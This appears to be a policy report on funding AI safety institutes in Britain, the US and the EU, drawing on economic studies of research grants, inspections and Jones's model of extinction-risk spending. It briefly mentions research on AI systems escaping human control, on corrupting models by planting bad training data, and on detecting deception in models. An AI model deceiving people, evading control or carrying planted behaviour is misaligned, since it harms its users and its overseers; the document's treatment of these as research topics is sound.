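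### Why Britain and America are a poor experiment

AISI published about 40 blog posts between February and late October 2026, while the American centre went quiet. AISI is better funded, but the two bodies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of money.

AISI and the American centre have different mandates. AISI studies both how systems might escape human control and how people might misuse them. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the American centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", assess foreign competitors and guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. A centre that spent its time on the last two tasks would publish less safety research, even with AISI's budget.

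AISI can also pay above normal civil service rates, which helps it hire from AI companies. The American centre has better access to models. It is close to the companies and their government, while Anthropic has refused to give AISI at least one model. AISI might get more from its money with the American centre's access, as might the American centre with AISI's freedom to publish.

Frequent changes of director don't by themselves explain the difference, because AISI also changed directors and kept publishing throughout. Oliver Ilott held the post in November 2024, Adam Beaumont in December 2025 and Henry de Zoete by autumn 2026. A vacancy combined with political pressure might still stop an institute from publishing.

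The two bodies differ in at least five ways, and any of these, or some combination, could explain the gap in output. Following one body over time would help only if its budget changed while the rest stayed roughly the same. The American budget hardly changed in 2026, and AISI's extra £120 million comes soon after its move to the Cabinet Office.

### What the grants have produced so far

It is mostly too early to judge AISI's grants. AISI announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project in February 2026. Researchers must hire people, run experiments and get through peer review, so a project that began that spring may well not publish its first major paper until 2027. The 20 Systemic Safety Grants date from April 2025, so they are a better place to look for early results.

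Most mentions of these programmes in AISI's list of publications up to late October are announcements of funding or winners. The researchers may have published more elsewhere, because universities normally publish in journals and at conferences rather than on a funder's website. AISI had earlier paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work and how to test for it, and the results came out in 2024. The interviews gave testers ideas for what to measure, but the connection to reduced risk is indirect.

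AISI's staff have produced more than its grantees so far. In December 2025 they published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. With Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they also found that it may be easier than researchers had thought to corrupt a model by planting bad material in its training data. Staff can start work as soon as they arrive, while grantees must wait for a competition, a decision and a contract. A comparison of output per pound would therefore favour in-house research for the first few years, even if the grants eventually produced better work.

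The condition that AISI should support work others cannot or do not take forward is easier to check than the quality of the results. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, sorted 80 papers on safe AI development by approach. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and few or none covered some areas, such as building systems that are safe by design. A grant in a neglected area is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise be done than one in an area where three rich companies already have large teams. But the companies may neglect an approach because they think it won't work, so filling a gap isn't enough to justify a grant.

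### Counting safety papers

Bibliometric studies count and classify publications across the whole field, not just those from one funder. The best-known count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, which estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research. The number of safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, before the first AI safety institute opened, so the institutes did not cause that growth. To show that they had an effect, a later count would have to find growth beyond the earlier trend.

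The 2% depends heavily on how a computer program classifies the papers. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers usually train a classifier on a smaller set that people have labelled by hand. Because safety papers are rare, even a small rate of false positives matters:

*measured share = (true share × proportion found) + (share of other papers × proportion wrongly included)*

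Suppose 2% of papers are about safety, and the classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly includes 1% of the other papers. The measured share would be about 2.6%, and 38% of the papers counted wouldn't be about safety. If the true share then doubled to 4%, the measured share would rise to about 4.2%, an increase of only 61%. These error rates are invented, but they show how a classifier that sounds accurate can mislead people about both the size of a small field and its growth.

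The count also depends on how safety research is defined. Under the wide definition, a paper on making image recognition work in fog may count because self-driving cars need it, even though it has little to do with frontier models. The count can rise without any new safety research if more researchers start to call ordinary reliability work "alignment".

Working out who paid is harder still. Bibliometric databases take funders from the acknowledgements, which list grants but rarely the employer's own money, so most company research appears to have no funder. An academic with three grants may acknowledge all three in every paper, and each funder can then claim the whole paper. Some grants also combine money from more than one funder. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, for example, uses money from Open Philanthropy, but a database may credit its papers only to the NSF.

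Papers funded by AISI would be hard to find by searching for the funder's name. Grantees may thank the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute, the Alignment Project, DSIT or UK Research and Innovation, and future papers may name the Cabinet Office, so a search for any one of these would miss some papers. AISI could avoid much of the problem by giving every grant a number, asking researchers to cite it and publishing a list of the papers that do.

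## What studies of public spending in other fields show

Even a complete list of the papers AISI funded wouldn't show which ones the researchers would have written anyway. Finding that out requires comparing people or institutions that received money with similar ones that did not. AI safety has too few institutes, with too short a record, for such a comparison, so probably no one has produced a convincing causal study yet.

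Economists have made such comparisons in medical research, defence research, workplace safety and banking, where governments have spent money for decades and kept better records.

### How the funding-line comparison works

Because funders pick the strongest applicants, the winners would probably publish more than the losers even without the money. Economists get round this by looking at applicants who only just won or only just lost, a method called regression discontinuity. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, it works like this:

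1. A committee of scientists scores the applications, and NIH ranks them.
2. NIH funds them from the top until the money runs out. The last score to receive money is the funding line.
3. The economist looks closely at applications near the line. Those just above it are hardly better than those just below it, so luck largely decides who wins.
4. The economist checks that the two groups had similar records before the decision. If the winners had already published more, the comparison is unfair.
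5. The economist compares what the two groups publish afterwards.
6. Some applicants below the line still get a grant, because NIH makes exceptions or because they reapply. The economist corrects for this by dividing:

*effect of a grant = difference in output across the line ÷ difference in the share funded across the line*

Suppose 90% of applicants just above the line get a grant, and so do 40% of those just below it. If the first group averages 14.5 papers and the second averages 14, dividing the difference of 0.5 papers by the difference of 0.5 in the share funded gives one extra paper per grant.

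Those figures are invented, but *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) reached the same answer with real data. The study covered every application for a standard NIH research grant from 1980 to 2000, including the rejected ones. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The scientists would therefore have published about 14 papers without it.

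Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that good scientists who miss out on an NIH grant often find money elsewhere, so the comparison is partly between NIH's money and another funder's. The result therefore doesn't mean that NIH paid $1.7 million for a single paper. A grant's effect on science as a whole may be larger than its effect on the applicant, because when NIH funds the applicant, the other funder can support someone else. The same may be true of AISI's grants, since AI safety researchers can also apply to charities and companies.

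The method has other limits. It measures the effect on borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from a grant than the strongest applicants, and it can't show what would happen if a funder doubled its budget. Counting papers also doesn't measure their quality. When Benavente and colleagues (2012) applied the method to Chile's national research fund, they found that grants increased the number of publications but not their quality.

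AISI could keep the scores of its rejected applicants and try the same comparison, but it has too few grants. The first round of its Alignment Project funded 60 projects. If the number of papers per researcher has a standard deviation of 10, a study would need more than 1,500 applicants on each side of the funding cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting an average increase of one paper per researcher.

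### Whether public research replaces company research

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the funding line to compare whole areas of research instead of individual scientists. They relied on NIH's two-step ranking of applications. A committee of cell-signalling experts, for example, ranks a cancer application against other cell-signalling applications. The National Cancer Institute then compares that rank with other committees' ranks for other cancer applications. Whether cell-signalling research gets money therefore depends partly on who applied to the other committees that year.

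As a result, two areas with equally good applications can receive different amounts. The economists assumed that half of the applications within 25 places of the funding line would normally win, and treated any funding an area received beyond that as a windfall. They did this for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year between 1980 and 2005, and traced the grants to papers and then to patents that cited those papers.

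Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. In the 2015 version of their paper, the figure was 2.3.

The study also tested for crowding out. The economists counted all company patents on related subjects, including those that didn't cite any NIH-funded work. If public money had completely displaced company research, this total wouldn't have risen. It rose by 2.7 patents, slightly more than the 2.3 that cited NIH-funded papers directly. Some crowding out may have occurred, but other gains seem to have made up for it.

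More than half of the new patents concerned diseases other than the one NIH was paying to study. Safety research could also find uses outside its own field, so a funder that counted only safety papers would miss some of its effects. Some of those effects would be unwelcome. Methods for training models from human feedback, which came partly from safety research, also helped make chatbots commercially successful.

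NIH grants took a long time to produce practical results. Of those awarded between 1980 and 1985, only 20% produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug. Few people would call NIH a failure because of this, and three years is too short to conclude that a safety grant programme has failed.

Using another economist's figures for the stock-market value of a drug patent, Azoulay and colleagues also estimated that every $10 million of funding led to patents worth about $30 million, which they considered an upper limit. An AI safety finding, however, has no market price, and a company may lose money by acting on it.

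### Paying scientists to change the subject

To fill gaps in safety research, AISI often needs researchers to take up work they aren't already doing. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what this costs by studying NIH competitions on narrow topics the agency chose, such as treatments for opioid abuse. A typical competition offered $2 million to $3 million.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning NIH grants differed because of the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

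He then looked at which competitions scientists chose to enter. Skipping a well-funded competition on an unfamiliar topic for a smaller one closer to their own work shows how much they dislike switching. From many such choices, Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, measured by how closely the new project resembles their earlier work. An abstract of his earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of even a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year.

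Scientists' familiarity with a topic affected whether they applied for funding far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

The Alignment Project's average grant is about £450,000 (roughly $600,000), far below $4 million. If AI researchers were as hard to move to new topics as biomedical scientists, its grants would mostly attract people who already worked on something similar. They are probably easier to move, because a machine learning researcher can often use the same code and computers on a new problem, while a biomedical scientist may need new equipment, animals and permits. Reputation and training still make it harder to switch in both fields, so grants to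 doctoral students, who haven't chosen a subject yet, may change more careers per pound than grants to professors.

Myers also found that more productive scientists seemed to apply for the targeted grants. Their higher productivity may more than make up for the cost of getting them to switch, so targeted money isn't necessarily worse value.

### Higher salaries and more private spending

Much of a research budget goes to salaries, and training more researchers takes years. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to study how government research spending affects pay. Salaries rose significantly when spending increased, especially for specialists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to the article *Rerouting the pork barrel*, there was no such rise for mining, civil, industrial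 and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This contrast makes it less likely that the increase was part of a general rise in engineers' pay.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. He also argued that public money crowds out private research by raising researchers' salaries, because companies without government contracts have to match the higher pay and can then afford fewer researchers.

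Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in research that companies paid for themselves. The ITIF (2019), an American think tank, gave a figure of 4.3% for defence research in its summary of the paper.

Simply comparing industries would be misleading, because governments may fund industries where companies were about to spend more anyway. The published version, Moretti and colleagues (2025), therefore used changes in defence research funding, with data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Defence budgets depend more on wars and threats than on an industry's commercial prospects, so when a country's defence research budget rises, aerospace companies receive more funding for reasons that have little to do with demand for airliners.

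The two findings can both be true. Moretti and colleagues measured research spending, which rises when a company pays its existing researchers more. But higher pay can't explain everything they found, because the extra private research also raised productivity. Public projects may have given companies useful knowledge, or paid for laboratories that the companies could use for other work.

The 5% to 6% estimate does not apply directly to AI safety. It comes from industries where governments were already major customers, and CAISI buys almost nothing from AI developers. Doubling CAISI's $10 million is therefore no reason to expect American companies to spend 50% to 60% more on safety.

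### What happens when a grant budget doubles

In a simple model, the effect of public funding depends heavily on how much the supply of researchers responds to pay, which economists call the elasticity of supply. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in pay brings in about 5% more researchers.

Suppose a government pays for a whole field of 100 researchers at £100,000 each, and then doubles its budget from £10 million to £20 million. If all the money goes on salaries and everyone gets the same pay, the result is:

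*new pay = old pay × 2^(1 ÷ (1 + elasticity))*

*new number of researchers = old number × 2^(elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity))*

With an elasticity of 0.5, the field gains 26 researchers and pay rises to £159,000. At the old salaries, the 26 researchers would have cost £2.6 million. The other £7.4 million of the increase pays for higher salaries.

In AI safety, however, companies also employ researchers. Suppose the field has 500 safety researchers, 100 paid by the government and 400 by companies. If the government doubles its £10 million while companies keep their total at £40 million, total spending rises by a fifth, and pay rises by a factor of 1.2^(1 ÷ (1 + elasticity)).

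| Supply elasticity | Government pays everyone: new researchers | Government pays everyone: average pay | Government pays a fifth: extra researchers on grants | Researchers that companies lose | Researchers new to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | £178,000 | 72 | 56 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 26 | £159,000 | 77 | 46 | 31 |
| 1 | 41 | £141,000 | 83 | 35 | 48 |
| 2 | 59 | £126,000 | 88 | 24 | 65 |

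(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

With an elasticity of 0.5, the government could truthfully report that its grants supported 77 more researchers, but only 31 of them would be new to the field. The other 46 would have moved from companies, so a funder that counts only its own grantees will overstate the field's growth. Some of those moves could still be worthwhile, since people in public jobs can publish work that a company would keep secret.

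If companies instead keep all 400 of their researchers, the same elasticity means they would have to raise pay to about £125,000, and their spending would rise from £40 million to £50 million. A study of private research spending would record a 25% increase, although the companies employed no more people. The field would gain about 60 researchers, all of them on grants.

None of these elasticities comes from a study of AI safety. Goolsbee's results suggest a low figure for scientists in general, at least in the short run. The figure could be higher for AI safety because the field needs to attract only a small share of the people who work in AI. But it may be close to zero for years in work that needs rare expertise, such as judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

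### How fast a field can grow

The supply of researchers responds more to funding over ten years than over one, because higher pay and more posts lead more students to train as researchers. This is the main reason absorptive capacity, the amount of extra money a field can use well, depends on when the money arrives as well as on the total.

Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003 and then held it roughly flat. Universities had hired scientists and built laboratories while the budget was growing, and those scientists all needed grants afterwards. The share of applications that succeeded fell from nearly a third to about a fifth within a few years, and young scientists were among those who suffered most. If Congress had raised the budget to the same level more slowly, universities would probably have trained nearly as many people, and fewer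 of them would have been left without funding.

AISI could run into similar trouble if its extra £120 million arrives quickly and then stops. If it hires permanent staff, it may have to dismiss them when the money runs out, but if it offers only short contracts, it may struggle to attract people who already have secure, well-paid jobs. A smaller, lasting increase could pay for more useful work than a large one that ends after a year.

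Money for equipment is easier to absorb than money for people. An institute can rent computing power within weeks, but someone still has to design the tests and interpret the results, so computing can't replace staff for long.

A field can also run short of good projects. If a funder has already supported the strongest proposals, doubling its budget means funding lower-ranked ones. Among funded NIH applications near the cutoff, Azoulay and colleagues found no significant relationship between an application's rank and its later results. A funder that rejects many sound proposals could therefore spend somewhat more without a sharp fall in quality, but the finding is weak evidence about a funder that has run out of sound proposals.

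### Inspectors, bank examiners and drug reviewers

The best evidence on public spending to check what companies do comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. According to the Department of Labor's review, the study compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups, so a workplace that was always dangerous would not distort the result.

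The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers, according to results Levine (2012) presented to Congress. The economists found no effect on jobs, wages or sales. They could have missed a small effect, but the results make it hard to argue that such inspections ruin businesses.

The same team later studied a federal programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In 2023, Johnson, Levine and Toffel reported that an inspection again reduced serious injuries by about 9%, this time over five years. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen the workplaces better. A regulator with few staff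 may therefore gain as much from choosing better where to inspect as from a much larger budget.

In 1983, the federal agency that supervised American savings and loan associations, which mainly provided mortgages, moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff stayed behind, and examinations in the district fell sharply. Kandrac and Schlusche, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), found that institutions in the district then grew faster, took on riskier property investments and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. The rules had not changed, so the difference came from supervision.

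Texas also had an oil and property bust in the 1980s, so it is harder to tell how many of the failures weak supervision caused. The risky growth is better evidence of the effect of weak supervision, because it began before the worst of the bust. The episode is a warning for CAISSI, which has kept its budget while losing directors.

Under a 1992 law, pharmaceutical companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them to hire drug reviewers and commits to review deadlines. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that more staff led to faster reviews, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for them. However, the study had no comparable agency to use as a control, and the deadlines were introduced at the same time as the fees, so its evidence is weaker than that from the study on random inspections.

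Speed is also the easiest part of a reviewer's work to measure. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, an agency can meet its targets by making worse decisions, which is a risk for any AI testing body that must finish its tests before a company's planned release date.

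### What carries over to AI safety

The inspection results apply best to the EU AI Office, because its legal powers over models are comparable to those of the inspectors in these studies. California's inspectors can enter a workplace and order the owner to fix a hazard, and bank examiners can demand to see a bank's records. AISI and CAISSI lack comparable powers, and none of these studies shows that more money helps inspectors whom companies can turn away.

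The evidence on pay applies less directly to AISI. Goolsbee studied a government that spent enough on defence research to raise the salaries of whole professions. AISI is so small that its spending is unlikely to raise pay much across AI, but it faces the same shortage of people and has to pay market salaries. The more likely problem is that AISI hires someone who was already doing good safety work at a company, and the company doesn't replace them.

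A company might also do less testing of its own because a government institute will test the model for free, a form of crowding out that the pay studies don't cover. The NIH results are mildly encouraging, but drug companies want patents, which bring in money whether or not a university helped. Safety testing can delay a product, so an AI company has more reason to leave it to someone else. A regulator can prevent this by requiring companies to do their own tests first, but a voluntary institute has to rely on companies' concern for their reputations.

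The largest difference is in what researchers can measure. Injuries are common enough that researchers could detect a 9% fall across 818 workplaces. AI disasters are too rare to measure this way. Suppose the chance of one is 2% a year, and public spending halves it to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster rises from 82% to 90%. Halving the risk would be an enormous success, but ten years without a disaster would be almost as likely if the spending had achieved nothing.

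Smaller incidents may give researchers more data, since developers must now report the serious ones in Europe and California. With enough reports, economists could compare companies before and after closer supervision, as they have done with banks. They would have to allow for supervisors finding problems that would otherwise stay hidden, because reported incidents could well rise in the first few years as a result of the supervision working.

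## How much economic models say to spend

Economists can calculate how much government spending on AI safety would be worthwhile under assumed values for the risk of an AI disaster and the effect of money on that risk. They can't measure how far public money has lowered the risk. AI companies already employ safety researchers, so the first question is why a government should pay at all.

### Why companies may spend too little

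A developer bears only part of the harm its models may cause. Suppose a $200 million research programme would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than it owns, so it would gain at most $100 million from the programme and has no financial reason to fund it. These figures are invented, but the problem is standard in economics. The problem gets worse when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to a company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

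Safety findings also help rivals. If one company publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, its competitors can use it without paying for the failed attempts that came before. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply for this reason, and because most of its costs come up front. Governments usually justify grants for basic science in the same way.

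Companies may underinvest in only some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several that compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally pushes the product companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The language model's provider may spend too little, because much of the benefit goes to others. If this is right, public money is more useful for research on the underlying language models than for fixing faults that customers can see.

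Racing makes the shortfall worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their AI systems are slightly more capable than current safety methods can handle, but race if they are far more capable. Faster safety research makes racing less likely, but the firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can advance capabilities.

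Grants therefore address only one of these problems well. They can pay for findings that everyone uses, but they don't make a developer bear the harm it causes or wait for a rival. Liability, regulation or an agreement between companies would have to do that.

### Jones's model

The best-known estimate of how much to spend comes from the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The risk comes once, after about ten years.

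| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% |
| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 |
| V | Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 |
| θ | How fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer | 2 |

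The figure of 180 is $10 million, the value American agencies commonly put on a life when writing safety rules, divided by average consumption of about $56,000 a year. The model reduces this somewhat because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because they value the future slightly less than the present. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

Spending lowers the risk with diminishing returns:

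*remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−α × spending)*

Here α measures how well the spending works, and Jones set it to match ξ. The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar for safety does exactly as much good as another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranged that condition into a simple product:

*s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v*

In this formula, s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the remaining risk, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of future life in years of consumption. Jones multiplied values he considered low (1% for δ, 0.01 for η and 180 for v) and got 1.8% of GDP.

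The full model produced a much higher figure. At the baseline values, the best level of spending was 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the right amount at 1% of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

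### An apparent error in the units

The baseline result doesn't fit the numbers behind it. With GDP of about $86,000 a person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $136,000. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, less than the spending would cost.

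The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes the benefits look ten times as large as they should relative to the costs. In slides from August 2025, Jones described a baseline in which spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That spending would also be a bad bargain, since it would cost $86,000 a person for a benefit of $25,000.

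The last column of the table shows the results of solving the model again with both sides in the same units. Each row changes only one baseline assumption.

| Assumption | Jones's best share of GDP | Best share with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 1% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Risk of 5% | Not given | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | Not given | 15.8% |
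| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the total risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

In Jones's column, spending rises and then falls as money becomes more effective. Spending a lot isn't worthwhile when it hardly works, but when it works very well, a smaller budget is enough.

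With matching units, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's claim that a 1% risk justifies enormous spending, even for people who care only about themselves, is therefore wrong at his own baseline values. His broader conclusion still holds if the risk is higher. He cites median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others. At 5%, the best level of spending is still enormous, at 8.3% of GDP.

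Those estimates are shaky, though. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, quotes computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's complaint that many of the survey's questions are asked from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different survey, in which researchers in more than 90 countries answered an open question about what worried them most. Their answers suggest that most are not concerned about an existential threat. The two surveys could both be accurate, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

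### What the model means for a small budget

Nobody knows how much risk a year's GDP would remove, and the assumption matters less for real budgets than it seems. Jones chose it for spending in the trillions of dollars. The first few million may do far more good per dollar, because they pay for the most obvious tests and the best researchers. A simpler calculation works better at this scale:

*smallest worthwhile cut in risk = spending ÷ (population × value of a life)*

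The administration wants $27 million for CAISI in 2027, or about 8 cents for each of 342 million Americans. If a life is valued at $10 million, the centre would be worth its budget if a year of its work lowered the risk of extinction by at least 8 in a billion. To justify $310 billion, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

This is a strong argument for current budgets, since it is hard to believe that competent testing of dangerous models has an effect smaller than 8 in a billion. But nobody can tell an effect that small from zero, so the same argument would justify nearly any small programme that claims to prevent extinction, including a useless one. It also can't help a government choose between two such programmes.

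*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also gives a very large figure. In its model, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the risk from AI, even if that risk is around the low level suggested by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In return, the planner gets certain safety along with the very fast growth that AI is assumed to bring. No budget can guarantee that outcome, so the 10% is closer to an upper limit on the value of safety than to a recommended level of spending.

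Governments spend far less on extinction risks than the value of a life implies. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) generously estimates that the US spent $3 billion on asteroid defence over ten years. If that halved the risk to the population, as she guesses, the government acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's figure. Voters may not see extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths, or may find such small risks hard to judge. Countries can also wait for others to pay, since asteroid defence protects them all. Chevalier expects this to be a bigger problem with AI, because a country that holds back its own AI industry loses money while others catch up.

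Jones's "spending" also covers more than a research budget. He compares it with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during Covid-19, mostly through lost economic activity. Lashkari points out that it is unclear what the money for AI would buy, and that many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI development. If society delayed a profitable model by a year, the lost income would count towards Jones's total even if no laboratory received a grant.

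### Where spending targets come from

The most widely quoted target is for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which appeared in *Science* in May 2024. A media release carried in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* shortened the target to "at least one-third of their budgets", which would be unreasonable for a funder that also pays for other research, such as work on cancer.

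The target of spending a third of the AI research budget on safety is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of what the work costs. Its advantage is that safety funding would grow with AI research. But whether a government meets the target depends on what counts as its AI research budget. Under the 2027 request, CAISI would receive 37% of the funding for NIST's AI programme, which is enough to meet it. If the budget also includes the $467.8 million that senators have proposed for the Genesis Mission, the programme to speed up science with AI, the share falls to 5%.

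OpenAI made a similar promise in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The pledge didn't cover computing power acquired later, so it would shrink as a share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips.

Targets for the institutes come from several kinds of reasoning, and few start with a list of work to be done.

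| Proposal | Annual amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's request for CAISSI | $27 million | Posts, contracts and equipment |
| Representative Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | A starting point for negotiation |
| Matching Britain's share of public spending, according to IFP | $850 million | Another country's budget |
| Center for AI Policy | More, with no amount | Other countries' budgets and private investment in AI |
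| ARI and 25 other groups | More, with no amount | The importance of NIST's work |
| Pour Demain's staffing for the EU AI Office | About €17.5 million in pay | A recommended number of staff |

NIST's figure is the easiest to check, since Congress can ask whether 34 new posts are enough for the planned tests. It is also the most likely to be too low, because an agency asks for what the White House will accept. The Center for AI Policy did not estimate what the institute's tests would cost. In its letter, ARI asks Congress to fund NIST's AI work "fully" but doesn't define a full budget, so nobody could tell when Congress had done so.

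Estimates of current spending are also incomplete. The software engineer Stephen McAleese searched grant databases and estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column. AISI's budget alone was about $88 million the following year, so his total probably omits much of what governments and companies spend on their own staff.

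### Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators

Campaigners often compare AI safety institutes with older safety regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a budget of roughly $1 billion a year, the Federal Aviation Administration's safety office a little under $2 billion, and the Food and Drug Administration about $7 billion. CAISI's $10 million is about equal to the nuclear regulator's budget per working US power reactor.

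These bodies do different work. The nuclear regulator licenses reactors, inspects them for decades, and oversees radioactive materials used in hospitals and industry. The aviation office certifies aircraft, pilots and mechanics. The drug regulator also covers food, medical devices and tobacco. CAISI licenses nothing, and only a handful of companies build the models it tests most closely. The EU AI Office would be a fairer match, but it too deals with far fewer products than the three regulators.

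Government and industry also split the costs differently across these bodies. Drug companies pay for their own clinical trials, which the regulator then reviews, while AISI runs many of its tests itself. Company fees cover almost all of the nuclear regulator's budget and nearly half of the drug regulator's. Much of that funding is therefore not a public commitment, unlike AISI's.

NASA's planetary defence programme received about $300 million in 2025, 11 times what the administration wants for CAISSI, although Chevalier's figures make asteroids a much smaller threat than most AI researchers think AI is. These budgets show that a government can pay for technical oversight on a much larger scale once it decides an industry needs it, but they don't show how much an AI testing body needs.

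### Whether industry should pay instead

The companies create the risk and have far more money than the institutes, so it seems fair that they should pay. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that if developers had to insure themselves through a company they owned jointly, they would in effect be paying for shared safety research. An insurer would have good reason to prevent the accidents it covers, but less reason to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, which is the kind that worries Jones.

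Making companies pay for safety research also doesn't eliminate its cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that uses 50% of its computing power to develop better models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Extra safety research can take computing power from customers, who get less service now, or from development, which delays better models for everyone. In the model, taking it from customers early on lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lost about two months' worth of services. When the starting risk was 25%, it fell to 14%. Gan stresses that these results come from an imagined scenario and are not forecasts. Still, they suggest that a company's own computing power could matter more than any grant, because no public budget for safety research comes close to buying 5% of a leading developer's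 chips.

Charging companies is a sound way to raise the money, as long as the government decides how to spend it.

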